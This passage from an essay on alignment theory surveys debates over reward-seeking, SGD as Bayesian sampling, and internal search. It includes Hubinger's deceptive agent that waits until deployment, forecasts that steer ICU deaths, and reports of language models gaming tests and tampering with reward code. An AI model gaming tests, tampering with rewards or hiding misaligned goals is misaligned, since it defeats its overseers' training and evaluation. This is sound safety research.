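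The strength of this reply depends on the training data. If reward and task always coincide, the two policies have the same loss, so the loss can't select between them. But if a blocked camera leads the trainer to reward a dirty room once in every hundred episodes, the reward-seeking policy can score higher by blocking the camera. Real training has many such errors, which the red-object example leaves out.

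Turner answered that a reinforcement learner doesn't learn from rewards it never collects. He imagines an agent that has always received 1 unit of reward for finding raspberries and now faces a maze containing a blueberry worth 100. Suppose the agent enters the maze with probability q and otherwise finds a raspberry, where q is a logistic function of one adjustable parameter. The slope of its expected reward with respect to that parameter is 99q(1 − q). At q = 0.01 the slope is about 0.98, and the agent soon learns to enter. At q = 0.000001 the slope is about 0.0001, and the agent has only a 1 percent chance of entering even once in 10,000 episodes. Entering is the best policy in both cases, but the second agent is unlikely to learn it.

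Turner also suggested that a sophisticated agent might avoid the maze on purpose, to keep its taste for raspberries. Another commenter found this combination of abilities bizarre, since an agent that could foresee how the blueberry would change it could also foresee the reward. The commenter bet that EfficientZero, which plans with a learned model of its environment, would go for the blueberry, but nobody in the discussion tested this. The calculation with q doesn't require a sophisticated agent, and it shows that the lowest loss can be a poor guide to learned behaviour when the learner gathers its own data.

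### Counting the hypotheses that fit

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested whether training finds functions in proportion to how common they are. They trained the same network from many random starts, recorded how often each function appeared, and compared these frequencies with Bayesian sampling, which draws weights at random from the starting distribution and keeps only the networks that fit the training data. Doing this directly would take far too long, so they used a Gaussian process, a model that gives the exact distribution for an infinitely wide network.

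In their main experiment, Mingard and colleagues trained a network on 10,000 images of handwritten digits to label each digit as even or odd. The network had two hidden layers of 1,024 units each, and training stopped as soon as it labelled every training image correctly. They identified each function by its labels on 100 test images, which allows 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible functions. They collected a million samples with each method.

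Stochastic gradient descent and Bayesian sampling had 913 functions in common, which accounted for 97.70 percent of the training runs and 99.96 percent of the Bayesian samples. A few tens of functions made up 90 percent of the probability under either method, and the two probabilities for a given function typically agreed to within a factor of ten. The average error on the test images was 1.88 percent for stochastic gradient descent and 1.61 percent for Bayesian sampling. The agreement also held, with some variation, for other optimisers, clothing images and film reviews.

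Mingard and colleagues conclude that the architecture mostly determines which function is learned, because it makes simple functions far more common, and that gradient descent contributes only secondary differences. However, they also found that errors on different images were nearly independent, so the probability of a function is roughly a product of 100 separate error rates. Two methods that have high error rates on the same few digits will therefore also agree on the probabilities of whole functions, which makes agreement among 10³⁰ functions less remarkable than it sounds.

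There is a theoretical reason to expect some agreement between stochastic gradient descent and Bayesian sampling. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) shows that stochastic gradient descent would sample from the Bayesian distribution if its gradient noise were the same everywhere, equally strong in every direction and of the right overall size. But Chaudhari and Soatto measured very uneven noise in real networks. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025), Scherlis and Belrose call the claim that training samples from the Bayesian distribution "likely false" for real networks. They endorse a weaker claim, that the probability of training reaching a low-loss region is proportional to the region's volume, even if training doesn't sample fairly within it.

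Such volumes are extremely small. For a language model with 31 million weights, Scherlis and Belrose estimate that the chance of randomly drawing a network with nearly the same behaviour is about 1 in 10^360,000,000. Only the ratios between volumes matter for prediction. Scherlis and Belrose found that networks that had overfitted their training data occupied smaller regions than networks that did well on new data, as the volume account predicts.

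*Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (Peleg and Hein, 2024) challenged this account with networks small enough to sample directly. Peleg and Hein drew weights at random until they had 2,000 networks that correctly classified 16 images of the digits 0 and 7, and trained 2,000 others on the same images. An earlier study had found that random and trained networks did about equally well. With that study's starting weights, Peleg and Hein also found little difference. Random networks classified 82.8 percent of new images correctly, and trained ones 83.6 percent. But those starting weights are so large that the loss becomes tiny as soon as the network classifies every training image correctly, and training practically stops. With standard starting weights, the trained networks reached 96.3 percent.

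They also separated the effects of width and depth. Making the networks wider improved the trained ones but left the random ones about the same, so they credit the improvement to gradient descent. Adding depth hurt both kinds similarly, which suggests that the architecture is the cause.

The size of the training set may explain much of the conflict. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) studied networks whose weights could only be 1 or −1. It used a method from statistical physics to estimate how many weight settings fit the training data and reach each level of accuracy on new images. For the basic network on handwritten digits, typical random solutions reached 28.5 percent accuracy with 30 training images, compared with 55.9 percent for stochastic gradient descent. With 600 images, the gap was smaller, at 75.0 percent compared with 81.7 percent. But for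 a deeper network on clothing images, the gap grew from 6.1 to 6.8 points between 300 and 600 images.

Counting hypotheses therefore seems to work better as data accumulate, though nobody has shown this for large networks with ordinary weights. These experiments are also limited as evidence about behaviour, because they compare functions on new images from the same source as the training images. The rain program with two instruments would pass such a test no matter how it divided its weight between the instruments.

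### The dispute over Cohen's proposal

Michael Cohen (not the Cohen of the central-flow work) proposed a learner whose safety depends on keeping many hypotheses. The proposal concerns *inner alignment*, the problem of ensuring that a trained model pursues the objective it was trained on. The learner tracks the Bayesian weights of many models and acts only when the leading ones agree, so if the true model is among them, every action must be consistent with it. A bad model may match good behaviour for a long time, but when it departs from that behaviour, the models disagree and the learner can ask a human.

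Hubinger doubted that an analysis of this kind would apply to real training. He expected engineers to use local search, because it takes far less computation than tracking a large population of models. Even if gradient descent is approximately Bayesian, he thought it was closer to picking the single most probable model, and he saw no easy way to get the next most probable ones from it.

Kosoy saw no sharp divide between the two. She expected any effective learning algorithm to approximate Bayesian learning, in the sense that it needs only a reasonable amount of data relative to some rich initial weighting of hypotheses. She suggested that engineers could get several leading models by training from several random starts. Hubinger replied that networks from the same training process tend to behave alike, so they might all make the same mistake.

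Mingard and colleagues' results support part of each position. Stochastic gradient descent approximated Bayesian sampling on their problem, as Kosoy would expect. But a safety guarantee must cover rare cases, and 2.30 percent of their training runs ended at functions that never appeared among a million Bayesian samples. The training runs were concentrated on a few tens of functions, which fits Hubinger's remark that separate runs behave alike, although the Bayesian samples were even more concentrated.

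Kosoy then suggested training a predictor on a wide range of artificial environments, with a reward scheme that lets it decline to answer when unsure. If the real world resembles a draw from the same range, a model that makes almost no errors in training should make few afterwards. Hubinger responded by imagining two agents. One contains the full objective that its designers intended, and the other contains some simple goal and behaves well in training because this serves that goal. Both look the same in training, and the second may be simpler. Kosoy replied that such an agent couldn't delay misbehaving until deployment if it couldn't tell deployment from training. Hubinger thought that any useful system could tell, since internet text alone would be enough to work out roughly what year it was.

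By the end they agreed that the difficulty lay in Kosoy's assumption that deployment resembles a draw from the training environments. Many-hypothesis learners face this difficulty too. A learner that keeps a single hypothesis also lacks a second one whose predictions could disagree with the first.

### Following the path

A toy model known as Tessellating Hills shows how a path can end somewhere that neither the lowest loss nor a count of hypotheses would suggest. A learner adjusts 17 numbers, x₀ to x₁₆, to lower the loss

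−x₀ + ε(x₁h₁ + x₂h₂ + … + x₁₆h₁₆).

Each h is a pattern of hills made from five random waves and repeats every 2π in each direction, and ε is 0.0025. With x₁ to x₁₆ at zero, the loss is −x₀, which falls without limit as x₀ rises. Anyone who looked only for low loss would expect x₀ to keep rising.

The learner starts with every number at zero and takes steps of fixed length down the slope, with random noise of about the same length. For about the first 2,500 steps, x₀ rises steadily while the other numbers wander. Then some of the others grow rapidly, and after about 4,000 steps x₀ gets stuck in a valley.

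The hills can trap the learner because they grow as it moves. The height of pattern h₇, for example, is proportional to x₇. If its ridges deflect the learner toward higher x₇, they get higher and deflect it more strongly. A pattern whose steepest slope along x₀ is 4 can cancel the pull on x₀ once its own number reaches 100, because 0.0025 × 100 × 4 = 1.

The model's author interprets this as selection among the 16 patterns, in which those that best reinforce themselves outgrow the others, and calls the winning combination a "demon". A commenter reproduced the stall with a single pattern and a larger ε. With only one pattern there is nothing to select among, so the commenter suggested that the learner gets caught on the first ridge that doesn't run at right angles to x₀. The author replied that some random choices of waves produced no stall. The commenter examined one of these and found that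 its ridges ran exactly at right angles to x₀, but that progress still slowed sharply after about 15,000 steps.

The version with one pattern shows that a stall doesn't require selection, but selection could still occur with 16 patterns. The published charts can't settle this because they come from a single run. Running the model many times would show whether the patterns that reinforce themselves most strongly at the start usually win. The author concedes that the model is contrived and offers little evidence about how often such traps occur in real networks. The model also doesn't support the view that the learner optimises nothing, since the learner follows the slope of one fixed loss throughout. The loss fails to predict the result because the learner reaches a local valley, as in Weissmann's capture theorem.

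### Whether training favours internal search

A trained network might itself contain a search process that considers several possible outputs and picks the one that does best by some standard. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) argues that training may favour this because a search procedure is a compact way to produce complicated behaviour. The network needs to store only a goal and a method of searching for ways to reach it, instead of the right response to every situation.

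*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022) argues that gradient descent doesn't select for short descriptions. A very short program can sort a list by shuffling it until it is in order, but for ten items this takes 3.6 million shuffles on average. A programmer may accept a slow program because it is easy to write, but a network has a fixed number of layers and a fixed amount of arithmetic per layer. If it searches, each candidate it evaluates uses computation that could have gone into a better direct response. The essay therefore predicts that gradient descent will find bundles of useful shortcuts more often than it finds explicit search.

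The argument has limits, several of which the essay points out. It doesn't rule out internal control, in Demski's sense, so a network could still steer toward a target as a thermostat does. Search may also be worthwhile in problems with few shortcuts, such as random mazes. Evolution is a poor guide here because a small genome has to describe a brain compactly, whereas networks trained by gradient descent have more weights than they need.

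Some of the disagreement in the comments was about the word "search". John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, uses it for any general method that takes a problem and returns a good solution, and notes that people solve hard problems mostly through subproblems and analogies. The essay's author uses it only for processes that compare many candidates, so much human reasoning would not count. On Wentworth's definition, a bundle of general-purpose shortcuts could still be a search process.

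Another commenter argued that simple behaviours occupy more of the space of weights, so training from a random start will tend to find them, even though gradient descent never measures description length. The author replied with the example of a network that is a single square matrix of weights. Matrices that send different inputs to the same output are in a sense simpler, but a random matrix almost never does this. So simpler behaviours don't always occupy more of the space, and it is unknown whether internal search does.

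The essay's premise of a fixed budget has also weakened since 2022. Current language models often write thousands of words of reasoning before they answer, so they can try several approaches even if a single pass through the network has room for only one.

### A forecast that decides who gets care

Each method gives a different answer to whether a predictor trained by gradient descent will learn to steer the world toward its forecasts. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to any patient whose predicted chance of dying is above 70 percent. One type of patient has a 90 percent chance of dying without extra care and a 20 percent chance with it. Suppose a program stores one forecast p for these patients and its loss is the squared error.

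If we count the forecast's effect, the loss is lowest at exactly 70 percent. At that forecast patients get no extra care, 90 percent of them die, and the expected loss is 0.13. If the forecast were just above 70 percent, extra care would save most of them, but the loss would be 0.41 because the forecast would be far from the resulting death rate of 20 percent. So a learner that reached the lowest loss would steer outcomes toward predictable deaths rather than toward making its own forecast accurate.

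If each update treats outcomes as fixed, the forecast hovers around 70 percent and never settles, because a death rate of 90 percent pulls it up whenever it is below the threshold and a death rate of 20 percent pulls it down whenever it is above. Near the threshold, the average upward step is proportional to 0.2 and the average downward step to 0.5, so they balance when two in seven patients get extra care. The overall death rate is then 70 percent, so the forecast is right on average. The expected loss is 0.21, and more patients survive than when the loss is lowest, even though the program never takes its own effect into account.

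The result is different again if the program learns only from records that predate its use. In those records 90 percent of such patients died, so it forecasts 90 percent. Once the hospital uses the program, every such patient gets extra care and only 20 percent die. The forecast is badly wrong, but this is the best result for the patients.

Counting hypotheses is most relevant to this last case. Suppose a large network learns from the old records. One hypothesis forecasts from symptoms, and another does the same in training but would choose forecasts for their effect if it had the chance. Both have the same training loss. The second must also be able to recognise and use its influence, so it is plausibly rarer among the possible weight settings. But no sampling experiment has measured this, and, as Hubinger's imaginary agents illustrate, a policy with a simple goal might be the simpler one.

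The path gives the most detailed prediction here because the program has one adjustable number and we know exactly how the hospital reacts. For a large network among many users, nobody could do the calculation.

### How steering could still arise

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, gives a reason to expect less steering than the lowest loss suggests. When a language model learns to guess a hidden word in a text, the word is already fixed, so the guess can't change it. Byrnes calls such a guess a "postdiction". He says people also use models to make real predictions but don't usually train on them, and when they do, the outcome is fixed by the time the model is updated.

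This gives strong protection when a model learns from existing text, the offline case Maxwell had in mind. The protection is weaker when a model learns from the results of its own forecasts, as the hospital's program does, and disappears when policy-gradient training rewards those results.

Hudson lists four routes by which steering could arise even if nobody runs a gradient through a forecast's effects. One is that the model may contain a search process, by design or as a result of training, that chooses forecasts by their expected score. This route depends on how the dispute about internal search is resolved and on what the search is for, since a model could search for the most accurate description of events without accounting for its own effect on them.

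Another route is to add a different kind of selection to gradient descent. Hudson mentions economic competition and population-based training. In Krueger and colleagues' experiments, population-based training led learners to manipulate later rounds. If a hospital tried several programs and kept the one with the lowest error, it would choose a program that always forecast 70 percent over one whose forecasts hovered around 70.

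Steering could also come from generalisation. A model trained only on historical data may start to influence outcomes once people use it, and its training gives no direct evidence about what it will do then. Finally, developers might build powerful models without gradient-based updating, such as through repeated trials that score each forecast after people have reacted to it.

Selection and trials leave signs in the training process that an engineer can look for. Generalisation is harder to check, because when the loss is always measured on fixed outcomes, a model that would exploit its influence gets the same loss as one that wouldn't.

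Hudson's remedy is to train two or more predictors and score each by its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others. If one predictor makes the outcome easier to predict, it raises the others' accuracy as much as its own, so its score doesn't improve. Hudson proves that, with a suitable rule for choosing actions, every predictor then scores best by giving honest predictions about the action that the decision-maker takes. In a toy environment, this training also removed manipulation that a model had already learned, and did so faster than just removing the incentive to manipulate.

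### Whether language models pursue their score

Language models trained by reinforcement learning provide some evidence on the dispute between Turner and his critics. In a later essay, Turner distinguishes two things that people call "reward hacking". In *specification gaming*, a model finds an unintended way to get a high score, for example by writing the expected test answers into its code instead of solving the problem. In *reward optimisation*, it tries to raise the score for its own sake, perhaps by overwriting the code that computes it.

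Turner says that language models up to 2025 often gamed specifications, and that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the worst he had used in this respect. But he sees almost no sign of reward optimisation. His main evidence is an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead a model by stages toward editing its own reward function. By his count, the model did so in only 8 of about 33,000 trials.

The experiment measures tampering, which is only one form of reward optimisation. A model could also choose every action for its expected score without altering the code that computes it. Turner acknowledges that nobody has a reliable test for this. When a model's written reasoning mentions "reward", the word may be shorthand for doing well or a term picked up from texts about AI, or the model may value reward, either as a means to some other goal or for its own sake.

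The commenter who defended the lowest loss would expect specification gaming, since hard-coded answers pass the tests as well as a real solution does and are often easier to find. The model need not care about passing tests, because a habit of writing code that passes would produce the same behaviour. So low loss predicted the behaviour well in training, but we can't infer from it what such a model would do if it could raise its score in an entirely new way.

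Turner now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, partly because language models have already learned about reward before reinforcement learning begins. Training could not strengthen thoughts about the button in his robot example because the robot had none, but a language model might have such thoughts about reward. He still predicts that ordinary training won't produce reward optimisation. His prediction fails if a model both chooses reward over task completion more than 70 percent of the time across varied tasks, without instructions or demonstrations to do so, and tries to influence the reward signal. The second condition makes the prediction easier to defend, because a model that pursued its score without trying to influence the reward signal would not count against it.
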